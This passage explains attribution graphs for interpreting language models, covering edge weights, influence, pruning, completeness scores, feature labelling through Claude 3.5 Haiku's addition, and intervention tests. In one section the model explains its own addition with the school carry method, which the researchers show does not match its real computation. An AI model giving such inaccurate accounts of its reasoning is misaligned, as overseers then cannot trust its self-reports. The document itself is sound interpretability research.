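The weight of an edge is the source's direct contribution to the target. For a source feature $s$ in layer $\ell_s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer $\ell_t$, it is

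$$a_{s\to t} = z_s\, w_{s\to t}, \qquad w_{s\to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le k < \ell_t} \left(d_s^{\,k}\right)^{\top} J_{k\to t}\; e_t .$$

Here $z_s$ is the activation of the source, $d_s^{\,k}$ is the decoder vector it uses to write to layer $k$, and $e_t$ is the encoder vector of the target. The sum runs over every layer the source can write to before the target reads its input. The matrix $J_{k\to t}$ connects the place where the source writes to the place where the target reads. We call $w_{s\to t}$ a virtual weight because it acts like a weight between two neurons but is not stored in the model.

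The matrix $J_{k\to t}$ is a Jacobian, a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another does. It sums all the linear routes from the source to the target. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's attention weight and linear transformation. The normalisation denominators are treated as fixed scale factors. If the source and target are at the same token, no head is involved, and the source writes only once, then apart from that scaling the formula reduces to the product $z_i(d_i \cdot e_j)$ that Dunefsky and colleagues used for per-layer transcoders.

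Suppose a source feature has an activation of 2 and writes to two layers before the target. Its two writes reach the target with strengths of 0.3 and 0.1. The virtual weight is 0.4, and the edge is

$$2 \times (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8.$$

Say the target has three more incoming edges, with weights of 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1. Its pre-activation is then

$$0.8 + 0.5 - 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2.$$

The target is active at 1.2 if its threshold is 0.9, but if the threshold were 1.5, its activation would be zero and it would have no node in the graph. The edge of −0.2 means that its source reduced the target's activation. The sum is exact because the CLT's encoders have no bias terms, which would add a constant.

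An edge covers only the direct effect of its source on its target. If the source also activates a third feature that in turn activates the target, that indirect effect appears as a path of two edges.

Edges into an output node follow the same formula, except that $e_t$ becomes the vector the model's last matrix uses to score the token, minus the average of those vectors over the vocabulary. Subtracting the average removes effects that change every logit by the same amount, since these don't change any probability.

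The software finds the edges with a backward pass, a standard procedure in neural network training that computes how one number depends on everything earlier in the network. This avoids adding up the routes one by one. To find the edges into a feature, the software starts the pass at the feature's pre-activation and uses stop-gradients to treat the attention patterns, the denominators and the MLP outputs as constants. Holding the MLP outputs constant limits the result to direct effects. The pass yields a vector for every earlier layer and position, and the dot product of that vector with whatever a source wrote there gives the edge. One backward pass gives all the edges into one target, and the software repeats it for every feature node and output node. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of active features, and so roughly with the length of the prompt.

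### An invented acronym

Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the graph by giving 18L the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which names a made-up organisation. The model completes the acronym with "DAG". (The output token is actually "dag", because the tokenizer marks capitals with a separate "Caps Lock" token.) The model is unlikely to have memorised the answer, since the organisation doesn't exist. Because it outputs all three letters as one token, it has to combine the initials of three words before it outputs any of them.

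The graph shows three main paths, which start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". At each of these words, features for the word are active. Attention heads carry their output to the end of the prompt, where it activates features that promote the word's initial in the right place in the acronym. The researchers write these as "say D_" or "say _A", with the underscore for an arbitrary letter. The path from the middle word, for example, goes

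"Analytics" → "say _A" → "say DA_" → "say DAG" → the output "DAG".

The last three groups of features before the output are in layer 13 or later, so the model assembles the acronym in roughly the last third of its 18 layers. Each word's features also have a direct edge to the output. These edges represent information that attention heads carried to the final position and that affected the logit without passing through another feature.

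Besides spelling out initials, the model has to continue with an acronym and skip the N that is already there. The graph includes features for being inside an acronym and for being just after an N at the start of one, and both have positive edges to "DAG".

In the graph, the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by affecting where the attention heads look, which the graph can't show because its attention patterns are frozen. If they are right, the graph explains how the model puts the letters D, A and G together but leaves out part of how it selects the words to take them from.

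The diagram that supports this account has a few boxes, each representing several features. The full graph is far larger.

### Influence

The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of active features. Haiku's largest CLT averages 235 active features per token, or about 4,700 feature nodes on a 20-token prompt. If every feature is linked to every feature in a later layer at the same or a later position, the graph has around five million edges between features, most of them tiny.

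To decide which nodes to keep, we need a measure that includes every path from a node to the output, however many steps it has, because a node can matter without a strong direct edge to the output. In the acronym graph, for example, "Analytics" affects the output mainly through "say _A" and the features that follow it.

Ameisen and colleagues start by replacing each edge weight with its absolute value and dividing it by the total for its target:

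$$A_{t,s} = \frac{|a_{s\to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |a_{s'\to t}|}.$$

Each row of the matrix $A$ is a target and each column is a source, and the row of every node with incoming edges sums to 1. For the target in the worked example, the absolute values 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 add up to 1.6, so the normalised weights are 0.50, 0.31, 0.13 and 0.06. The negative edge counts as a positive share. Influence therefore measures how strongly a node is involved, but only the signed edges show whether it promoted or suppressed the output. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative edges to zero as an alternative.

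The strength of a path is the product of the normalised weights along it. The entries of $A$ contain the paths of one step, those of $A^2$ the paths of two steps, and so on. The total over all lengths is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Series of this kind often raise questions of convergence, but this one simply ends. Edges run only from earlier layers to later ones, so no path can have many more steps than the model has layers, and all higher powers of $A$ are zero.

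A node's influence on an output is its entry in that output's row of $B$. If the graph has several output nodes, Ameisen and colleagues average their rows, weighted by the probability of each token. Their main text defines this correctly, but the pseudocode in their appendix multiplies $B$ by the probabilities from the wrong side. Followed literally, the pseudocode would give every node a score of zero, because it adds up the influence of output nodes on other nodes, and output nodes have no outgoing edges.

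The influence of a node is also the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it. The walk chooses each edge with a probability equal to its normalised weight and stops when it reaches a node with no inputs.

In a small example graph, the output gets 0.4 of its input from feature 1, 0.3 from feature 2, 0.2 from an error node and 0.1 directly from token A. Feature 1 gets 0.75 from token A and 0.25 from the error node. Feature 2 gets 0.8 from token B and 0.2 from the error node. The nodes, sorted by influence, are as follows.

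| Node | Influence on the output | Cumulative share of all influence |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | 0.40 | 24% |
| Token A | 0.10 + 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.40 | 47% |
| Error | 0.20 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.36 | 68% |
| Feature 2 | 0.30 | 86% |
| Token B | 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24 | 100% |

Token A has only a weak direct edge to the output, but it is as influential as feature 1 because it supplies most of that feature's input. The influences add up to 1.7 rather than 1 because a walk back from the output can pass through more than one node.

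Ameisen and colleagues checked whether this measure identifies features that affect the original model's output. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the output probabilities changed. A feature's influence predicted this change better than its direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation.

### Pruning

Pruning removes nodes first and then edges. The algorithm ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the highest-ranked ones until they account for about 80 per cent of all influence. It then normalises the smaller graph again and scores each remaining edge by multiplying its normalised weight by the influence of its target. For an edge into an output node, it uses the token's probability instead of influence. It keeps the highest-scoring edges until they account for about 98 per cent of the total score.

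The sources differ slightly on the cut-off rule. The printed pseudocode keeps a node only if the cumulative share, including that node, is no higher than the threshold. In the small graph, adding feature 2 raises the share from 68 to 86 per cent, so this rule drops it at a threshold of 0.8 but keeps it at 0.9. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* describes the rule as keeping the smallest set of top nodes that reaches the threshold, which would keep feature 2 at 0.8 too. Except when nodes tie, the two rules differ by at most one node, which hardly matters in a graph with hundreds.

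Ameisen and colleagues chose both thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary. The *circuit-tracer* package has the same defaults, but users can change them, and *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) used an edge threshold of 95 per cent instead of 98. The default thresholds reduce the number of nodes by a factor of about 10 and the number of edges by about 500, depending on the length of the prompt. Most of the reduction in edges comes from removing nodes, because a tenth of the nodes can have only about a hundredth of the connections. Removing edges separately contributes roughly another factor of five.

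Building the full graph for a long prompt only to discard nearly all of it is wasteful, because every feature node costs a backward pass. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also have an adaptive version, which builds the graph outwards from the output:

1. Compute the edges into the output nodes.
2. Estimate the influence of every node found so far. Nodes whose own inputs are still unknown count as errors for the time being.
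3. Take the most influential of these unexplored nodes, compute the edges into them, and go back to the second step.
4. Stop after exploring a set number of nodes.

This method is greedy, so it could in principle miss a feature whose influence runs through many weak intermediate nodes. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* used a similar shortcut and limited each graph to the 7,500 most influential feature nodes, partly to save memory.

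### How much of the computation a graph accounts for

Error nodes can't be traced back to earlier nodes. If most of the influence on the output comes from them, the graph may explain little, even if the rest of it is easy to read. Ameisen and colleagues measure this problem with two scores, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the formulas.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that comes from the prompt's tokens along paths free of error nodes. Every backward walk ends either at a token or at an error node, so the score is simply the summed influence of the embedding nodes. In the small graph it is

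$$0.40 + 0.24 = 0.64,$$

and the remaining 0.36 belongs to the error node.

The completeness score gives credit for paths that are only partly explained. For each node $v$ with incoming edges, let $f_v$ be the share of its input that doesn't come from error nodes. Completeness is the average of $f_v$, weighted by each node's influence on the output, and the output itself counts with a weight of 1. In the small graph, $f$ is 0.8 for the output, 0.75 for feature 1 and 0.8 for feature 2, so the score is

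$$\frac{1 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.75 + 0.3 \times 0.8}{1 + 0.4 + 0.3} = \frac{1.34}{1.7} \approx 0.79.$$

Completeness is the share of single steps in the backward walk that avoid an error node, and the replacement score is the share of whole walks that do. The replacement score is usually lower because a walk with several steps has several chances to hit an error node.

The same scores show what pruning costs, if the removed nodes are counted as errors. With a threshold of 0.9, the printed rule removes token B from the small graph, and feature 2 loses its only explained input. Completeness falls from 0.79 to 0.65. With a threshold of 0.8, feature 2 goes as well, and completeness falls to 0.57. (Dropping tokens from a graph this small is drastic, but the arithmetic is the same in a large one.)

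Ameisen and colleagues give figures for a real graph. Its prompt, which uses another invented acronym, is "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", and the model continues with "SG".

| Node threshold | Nodes kept | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Lowering the pruning threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by only 0.04. Lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12. Each removed node matters more as the graph shrinks, and the default threshold is roughly where further pruning starts to reduce completeness substantially. A researcher who finds nothing intelligible in the default graph can raise the threshold, but then has to examine two to four times as many features.

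Even 55 nodes are too many to take in at a glance, and this prompt is short and simple. Pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. The diagrams in Anthropic's papers are smaller than the pruned graphs because the researchers select the parts they consider interesting and leave out necessary but dull features, such as those that only indicate that the prompt is a maths problem. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately did not compute scores for these selections, so a graph's completeness score doesn't measure how much of the computation the published diagram covers.

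### Path length, and cross-layer against per-layer transcoders

A shorter path from the prompt to the output has fewer links for a researcher to interpret. The powers of $A$ make path length easy to measure, since $A^n$ contains exactly the paths with $n$ steps. In the small graph, the tokens' total influence of 0.64 consists of 0.10 that arrives in one step, from token A directly, and 0.54 that arrives in two. The average path length is

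$$\frac{0.10 \times 1 + 0.54 \times 2}{0.64} \approx 1.8.$$

Ameisen and colleagues computed graphs for 18L with a CLT and with PLTs that also had 10 million features in total. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", which the model completes with "Denmark", the average path length was 2.3 with the CLT and 3.7 with the PLTs. One seven-step path in the PLT graph consists entirely of Copenhagen features, each of which activates the next. The CLT replaces this chain with features in the first layer that write to all later layers. A long chain is tedious to read, and if the transcoder at one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature, a researcher can't trace the chain back any further.

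But the original model may carry out this chain itself. In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of these interactions. If they also occur in 18L, the CLT graph is easier to read partly because it leaves out real steps.

The scores for a different prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via" (completed with "telephone"), show where the CLT's advantage lies.

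| Transcoder for 18L, 10 million features | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| PLTs | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and the PLTs have almost equal completeness scores but very different replacement scores. Path length can explain most of this. If each backward step in the CLT's graph has a 0.80 probability of avoiding an error node, a walk of 2.3 steps avoids them all with a probability of about $0.80^{2.3} \approx 0.60$. For the PLTs, the same calculation gives $0.78^{3.7} \approx 0.40$. Both results are close to the measured scores, but the path lengths come from the other prompt, so the fit may be partly luck. If this explanation is right, the CLT isn't much better than the PLTs at accounting for any one step, and its graphs lose less to errors because their paths are shorter. A single prompt is weak evidence, but in averages over the team's set of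 260 prompts, switching from PLTs to a CLT also improved the scores more than any other change of method. Adding features helped too, with diminishing returns.

More recent scores are similar. Zhuo and colleagues computed graphs for 100 prompts with four CLTs for Alibaba's 36-layer model Qwen3-8B-Base. Completeness was between 0.89 and 0.90, and the replacement score was between 0.58 and 0.62. Only about a tenth of the input to each important node came from errors, but around 40 per cent of the influence on the output started at an error node. Longer paths in a deeper model would explain this, since keeping 0.9 of the influence at each of five steps leaves $0.9^5$, or about 0.59, but the team did not report path lengths.

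The team's own method, which ranks the features of all layers together and keeps the 360 strongest for each token, had the highest scores in that comparison. The CLT trained with JumpReLU had the second-highest replacement score, 0.59, even though its reconstruction error was the highest of the four, at 32 per cent. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, 452 per token, which give influence more paths around the error nodes.

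A weakness of the replacement score is that it ignores how many nodes are active. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out the extreme case, a graph that uses all of the model's own MLP neurons as nodes. Nothing has to be reconstructed, so there are no errors and the score is 1.0, but the graph has too many active nodes to read. A fair comparison therefore has to hold the number of active units fixed. At between 10 and 100 active units, transcoders from Google's Gemma Scope scored higher than a selection of neurons on 30 prompts, but transcoders that use the TopK activation function did not.

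## Labelling features, with addition as the worked case

After pruning, each feature in the graph has a number and weighted edges but no label. To interpret the graph, a researcher has to work out what each feature responds to and what it does.

### How a researcher reads a graph

Most of the evidence about a feature comes from text. The software shows the snippets from public datasets that activate the feature most strongly, along with some that activate it moderately or weakly, and highlights its activation on each token. It also lists the tokens whose logits the feature directly raises or lowers the most, which tends to be more informative for features in late layers. The feature's neighbours in the graph provide further evidence, since they show what activates it on this prompt and what it activates in turn.

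Ameisen and colleagues found two kinds of feature easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, activate on a particular token or a few closely related ones. Output features, common in late layers, promote a particular token or group of tokens. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" is an input feature and "say Austin" is an output feature. The middle layers contain more abstract features, such as those for Texas, which usually take longer to label. The researchers sometimes started from labels produced by Anthropic's automated system, but they generally found human labels more reliable.

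A feature's label only has to capture what matters for the prompt being studied. Lindsey and colleagues found that one of the Texas features in the Dallas graph is active on text about law and government in Texas. They counted it as a Texas feature because the legal part is irrelevant to finding the state's capital. In a graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues included a feature that is more active on the word "synergy" than on Michael Jordan. This makes labelling practical but gives the researcher a lot of discretion.

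### Supernodes and the interface

Several features in a graph often play nearly the same role, partly because large transcoders split one concept into many narrow features. In the acronym example, three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. The acronym depends only on the word's first letter, D, and all three features have positive edges to the same later nodes, so the researchers combined them into one supernode.

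The researchers generally wanted the members of a supernode to promote each other and to affect later nodes in the same direction. Their other criteria depended on the claim they were making. They grouped some features because they were active in similar contexts, and others because they promoted similar tokens or had similar edges. They also tried clustering features automatically by their decoder vectors or by their connections in the graph, but no automatic method produced all the groupings they needed. This is unsurprising if the right grouping depends on the question being studied, since neither the decoder vectors nor the connections include that information.

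The software then computes edges between supernodes. For each feature in the target group, it adds up the edges from the source group. It then averages these totals over the target group, giving more weight to features that get most of their input from outside the group.

Researchers do this work in an interactive interface. Clicking a node shows its text examples and connections. A researcher can follow a path, keep the important nodes in a separate subgraph and group them there. Lindsey and colleagues found the raw graph data "not particularly useful on its own" and count the interface among their most important contributions. They estimate that, when the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one to two hours. Testing that picture can take longer.

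### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Text examples can mislead, and for most subjects there is no independent way to check a label. Two-digit addition is an exception because a researcher can run every problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave the model all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with both numbers between 0 and 99, and recorded each feature's activity on the "=" token. They added the prefix because 18L does much better with it. Haiku doesn't need it and gets all of these sums right.

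The researchers drew the results for each feature as an operand plot, a square grid with the first number along one side and the second along the other. Each cell shows how active the feature is on that sum. For two-digit addition, the plot fully describes when the feature is active. The table below lists the main features for "36+59=", where an underscore stands for any digit. The last column gives the pattern each description implies.

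| Feature | Part of the calculation | Pattern in the operand plot |
|---|---|---|
| Add something near 57 | rough size | a broad stripe |
| Add something near 36 to something near 60 | rough size | a blurred patch |
| The sum is near 92 | rough size | a broad diagonal band |
| Add something ending in 9 | ones digit | thin stripes ten apart |
| Add _6 and _9 | ones digit | dots ten apart in both directions |
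| The sum ends in 5 | ones digit | thin diagonals ten apart |
| The sum ends in 95 | combined result | two diagonals, at 95 and 195 |

The model works on the rough size and the last digit of the sum in parallel. For the rough size, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. For the last digit, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate the "_6 + _9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Another path has intermediate precision. Late in the model, these results combine to give 95, the only number ending in 5 that is close to 92. The size estimate can be quite crude because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5.

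The "_6 + _9" feature acts as an entry in a lookup table, in the way that many people know by heart that 6 and 9 make 15. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" could not do this job directly from the two numbers. Attention brings information about both numbers to the "=" token, where their contributions add up. If a feature reads only these contributions, its pre-activation for $a+b$ has the form

$$p(a,b) = u(a) + v(b) + c,$$

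where $u$ and $v$ are the contributions of the two numbers and $c$ is a constant. It follows that

$$p(1,4) + p(2,3) = p(1,3) + p(2,4),$$

because both sides contain the same four contributions. Suppose the feature is active on 1+4 and on 2+3, as a feature for "the sum is 5" should be. Both terms on the left are then above its threshold, so at least one term on the right must be too. The feature would also be active on 1+3 or 2+4, which don't make 5. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint. The model gets around it with an intermediate step, in which separate features recognise pairs such as 6 and 9 or 7 and 8, and all of them activate the features for sums ending in 5.

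To test the graph, the researchers reversed the activity of one supernode at a time and measured the effect on later supernodes and on the answer. Reversing the ones-digit features of either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path and left the feature for sums near 92 mostly intact. Reversing the rough-size features of either number did the opposite. This is good evidence that the two paths are largely separate.

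The wrong answers from these changes are harder to explain. With the 6 suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as would be expected if it had added 9 to 9 and kept the original size of the sum. The same reasoning predicts 92 when the 9 is suppressed, from 6 plus 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers. The experiments are better evidence for the division into paths than for any account of what a damaged path computes.

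Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had already found similar heuristics by studying neurons. They described arithmetic in language models as a "bag of heuristics", each of which favours some range or pattern of answers. Ameisen and colleagues add the connections between the heuristics. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark started from the way models represent numbers, and found periodic patterns consistent with separate calculations of remainders, such as the remainder after division by 10. The two accounts overlap a good deal, but some important features in Haiku, such as one that promotes numbers starting with 95, don't fit a periodic description. Ameisen and colleagues also acknowledge that transcoder features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation.

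### The same feature in other texts

Lindsey and colleagues noticed that the "_6 + _9" feature was active on many text examples with no visible sum. One was a reference list citing volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model can predict the citation's year by adding the volume number to the year before the journal was founded (36 + 1959 = 1995). The graph for this citation contains five features from the simple addition problems, along with features for journals founded around 1960 and journals founded in years ending in 0. When the researchers replaced the "_6 + _9" feature with one for "_9 + _9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

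The feature was also active on a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so had to end at minute 45. It is still unexplained how the model recognises that such a text calls for addition and which numbers to add.

Sometimes the sum is only an intermediate result. Given the code "assert (4 + 5) * 3 ==", the model correctly continues with 27. The features for 4 + 5 directly promote the answer 9, but they also combine with features that indicate a further multiplication to activate the features that lead to 27.

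Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It described the method taught in school: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens. This didn't match the graph for the one-word answer it had just given, which contained the same lookup and rough-size features as the graph for the shorter prompt. The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model learning to do addition and to explain it in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe the school method. Training also shapes how the model calculates, but the calculation doesn't need to resemble those explanations.

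### What the labelling mistakes imply

Before they had operand plots, Ameisen and colleagues labelled the addition features from text examples alone and made numerous mistakes. They mistook a "_6 + _9" feature for one that represents sums ending in 5, because a number ending in 5 kept coming next in the examples. The operand plot distinguishes the two, since a feature for sums ending in 5 would also be active on 7 + 8. They also had trouble telling apart rough-size features of different widths. Some features seemed to respond to only a few inputs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether this was true or those inputs were just common in the dataset.

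These mistakes concern the distinctions on which the account of addition depends. If the lookup feature had kept its first label, the graph would not have shown the step from the two final digits to the last digit of the sum. For a subject like refusing harmful requests, nobody can list every input and draw the equivalent of an operand plot, and a graph may contain dozens of refusal features that differ only slightly. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that broad labels such as "harmful request" or "unknown entity" hide several distinct steps. Readers can therefore trust such labels to describe the general topic, but not the exact computation.

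### Beyond single prompts

The virtual weights behind a graph's edges depend on the prompt only through the attention heads and the normalisation. Without these, the weight between two features, $V_{s\to t}$, is the same on every prompt. A researcher could in principle read these weights once to get a wiring diagram for all prompts, but many of the largest weights make no sense. For a feature in 18L that promotes names of games, most of the strongest connections were to features that were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games. This is probably due to interference, in which nearly every pair of features has some weight between them because their vectors are not exactly perpendicular. If two features are never active together, even a large weight between them may have no effect.

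Ameisen and colleagues used 1,000 features from 18L and about 150 million tokens to check how common this is. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. They treat this as suggestive rather than conclusive, because their sample could have missed the rare tokens on which both features are active.

One way to avoid the problem is to study a narrow subject. When the researchers kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition prompts, most of the remaining connections were interpretable. Features for the individual numbers connect to lookup features, which connect to features for the sum, so the structure found for 36+59 applies to addition more generally.

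The other way is to take into account how often features are active together. The researchers multiplied each virtual weight by a statistic from a large sample of text:

$$\mathrm{TWERA}_{s\to t} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_t z_s]}{\mathbb{E}[z_t]}\, V_{s\to t}.$$

TWERA stands for target-weighted expected residual attribution. The fraction is the source's average activation, weighted toward tokens where the target is strongly active. It is zero if the source and target are never active together, which removes the connection. With this correction, many more of the game feature's top connections made sense.

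But the correction can make the ranking depend more on how often features are active together than on the connection between them. Many extremely small virtual weights get a high TWERA for this reason. TWERA also handles inhibition badly. If one feature always prevents another from becoming active, the two are never active together, so an important negative connection gets a score of zero.

### Interference in a one-layer model

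In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson directly measured which connections help a model and which harm it. They trained a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a transcoder with 4,096 features for its MLP, then wrote out the connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs as about 331 million virtual weights.

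One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", where the model has to continue "IN" with "E". The largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the outputs promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, it makes the prediction worse. The example is especially clear because both ends of the connection are ordinary tokens, so a badly learned feature can't explain the weight.

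Turner and colleagues gave each weight two scores. Helpfulness is the average increase in the model's loss when they remove the weight, so a harmful weight has a negative score. It is expensive to compute. Effectiveness is a cheaper estimate of how much the weight changes the output probabilities, whether for better or worse:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\right].$$

Here $a$ lists what the weight adds to each token's logit, and the variance is computed with the model's output probabilities $p$. If a weight adds $v$ to the logit of a single token with probability $p$, the variance is $p(1-p)v^2$. Adding 1 to the logit of a token with probability 0.2 gives an effectiveness of 0.08, while adding 2 to the logit of a token with probability 0.0001 gives only 0.0002. This is why the weight from "IN" to "utions" can be the largest and still be about a thousand times less effective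 than the most effective one.

Large weights sometimes made sense. For a feature active on Chinese text, the largest ones promoted pieces of Chinese characters. Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, while those of middling effectiveness were mixed. The loss was about 3.3 nats at the end of training. Removing the least effective 70 per cent of weights raised it by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85 per cent raised it by less than 0.1.

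However, this still left far too many connections to read. In a random sample, 47.6 per cent of the weights had positive average helpfulness. The team estimates that retaining 90 per cent of the total helpfulness would take 2.4 per cent of the weights, or about 8 million, though the model itself has only 2.9 million parameters. The team found effectiveness quite similar to TWERA and doubts that a better score would help much. They think researchers need to find different units, in which fewer connections matter. If even a one-layer model has this problem, a readable map of Claude's connections is a long way off, and graphs for single prompts remain the practical choice.

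### Automating the labels

Labelling by hand also limits how many graphs anyone can study. *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi, November 2025) proposed grouping features by how they behave on a set of related prompts. A language model suggests concepts that matter in the original prompt and writes variations on it, for example with California in place of Texas. The software records where each feature is most active on these probes. Fixed rules then classify each feature as detecting some content, representing a relationship, or promoting an output, and give it a name.

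Birardi tested the method on five short factual prompts with Gemma-2-2B and reports that it reduces analysis time from about two hours to between 10 and 20 minutes. The simplified graphs averaged 0.83 for completeness and 0.54 for replacement, compared with 0.90 and 0.70 for the full graphs. These scores depend on which features the method keeps, and barely on how it groups them.

Birardi tested the grouping itself by comparing it with clustering by cosine similarity on a prompt about Michael Jordan. Features within Birardi's groups were most active on the same token 2.3 times as consistently, and their activation patterns were 5.8 times as similar. But the method groups features by this kind of behaviour, so it was likely to do well on these measures. In another test, 25 of 39 features from the Dallas prompt (64 per cent) behaved the same way on the equivalent prompt about Oakland. These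 came mostly from early layers, while features that promote a specific answer came from later layers and didn't carry over. This evidence is all correlational, since Birardi did not change any feature's activity to see whether the labels predicted the result.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) group units by which prompt tokens activate them and which outputs they promote. Two units count as similar only if they match on both, which separates units with opposite effects on the output, as Ameisen and colleagues had wanted for their supernodes. Arora and colleagues applied this method to neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and tested each label by whether a language model could use it to predict the group's behaviour. On questions about state capitals, automatic labels did about as well as human ones at predicting which tokens activate a group (average correlations of 0.77 for automatic labels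 and 0.78 for human ones) and better at predicting the group's effect on the output (0.81 and 0.65). They generated several automatic labels for each group and kept the one that scored best on this test, which favours the automatic labels. A person still has to choose the number of groups.

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) tested a simpler method in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*. They had GPT-5 mini describe each feature from five text examples and the tokens it promotes, then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a heavily pruned graph and 60 cents for one with 585 features. On 100 questions like the one about Dallas, the method found a group for the intermediate state or country 97 times. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, so the groups affect the model's answers as well as having plausible names.

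Patel and colleagues also compared their groups with groups made by people on 15 graphs. A language model was given a group's description and had to pick out text that activates the group. It did about equally well with both kinds of group, scoring around 82 per cent when they were similar in size. But the method uses only the descriptions and ignores each feature's layer, position and connections. When they tried it on addition, the labels were too coarse to capture the known structure of the calculation.

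## Testing a graph by changing the model's activity

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, which may reach the same output as Claude by different steps. The path from Dallas through Texas to Austin is therefore only a hypothesis about Claude until someone tests it in Claude itself. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a critique of methods that try to explain models without such experiments, describes the Texas graph as a hypothesis that became a finding once the researchers intervened on Claude. It adds that this standard of evidence does not scale.

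### Constrained patching

An edge from a cross-layer feature combines what the feature writes to several layers, so changing its output at a single layer would test only part of the edge. Ameisen and colleagues therefore change the output over a range of layers, with a procedure they call constrained patching.

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record its MLP outputs, its attention patterns and the activations of the features.
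2. Choose the features to change, a factor $M$ by which to multiply their activations, and an intervention layer, which is the last layer of the range.
3. For each layer $k$ in the range, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded one:

$$\tilde m_k = m_k + (M-1)\sum_s z_s\, d_s^{\,k}.$$

4. Run the model with the MLP outputs in the range held at these values. After the intervention layer, the original MLPs respond to the altered residual stream as they normally would. The attention patterns keep their recorded values throughout.
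5. Compare the later features and the output probabilities with those of the unaltered run.

As before, $z_s$ is the activation of feature $s$ and $d_s^{\,k}$ is the vector it writes to layer $k$. A factor of 0 switches a feature off and a factor of −1 reverses it.

Adding the feature's decoder vector at each layer as the model runs would be simpler, but it can count the feature's effect twice. Suppose a feature in layer 1 accounts for one unit of MLP output in layer 2 and one in layer 3, and the layer 3 MLP produces its unit only in response to the unit from layer 2. Switching the feature off should reduce the total from 2 to 0. The simpler method subtracts 1 at layer 2, so the layer 3 MLP outputs 0, but the method still subtracts 1 there, which makes the total −1. Constrained patching sets layer 3 to its recorded output minus 1, which gives the correct total of 0. The simpler method's error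 could grow considerably with more layers.

Constrained patching prevents anything inside the range from responding to the change. If the range ends at layer 5 and the change affects a feature in layer 3, the patch overwrites at least part of what that feature would have done in layers 4 and 5. An alternative, iterative patching, recalculates the features inside the range so they can respond. But it does this with the transcoder instead of the original MLPs, so inside the range the experiment shows how the transcoder responds. Repeated encoding and decoding also lets errors build up. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing edges because it changes fewer things at once.

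### From Dallas to Austin

The simplified graph for "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has six supernodes: "Dallas", "state", "capital", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". The "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" features. In parallel, the "capital" features activate "say a capital". Together, "Texas" and "say a capital" promote Austin, both by raising its logit directly and by activating "say Austin". Alongside this two-step path, the graph has a direct edge from "Dallas" to "say Austin", which Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a shortcut.

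To test the graph, they set one supernode at a time to −2 times its original activity. The table's feature percentages are relative to each feature's activity in the unaltered run.

| Supernode inhibited | Main effect on other supernodes | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | | Austin 98% |
| Dallas | Texas and say Austin fall to 0% | Albany 34%, Sacramento 33% |
| Texas | say Austin falls to 21% | no token above 11%, Austin 6% |
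| capital | say a capital and say Austin fall to 5% or less | Texas 66% |
| say a capital | say Austin falls to 18% | Texas 76%, Austin 1% |
| state | moderate falls, none below 41% | Austin 91% |

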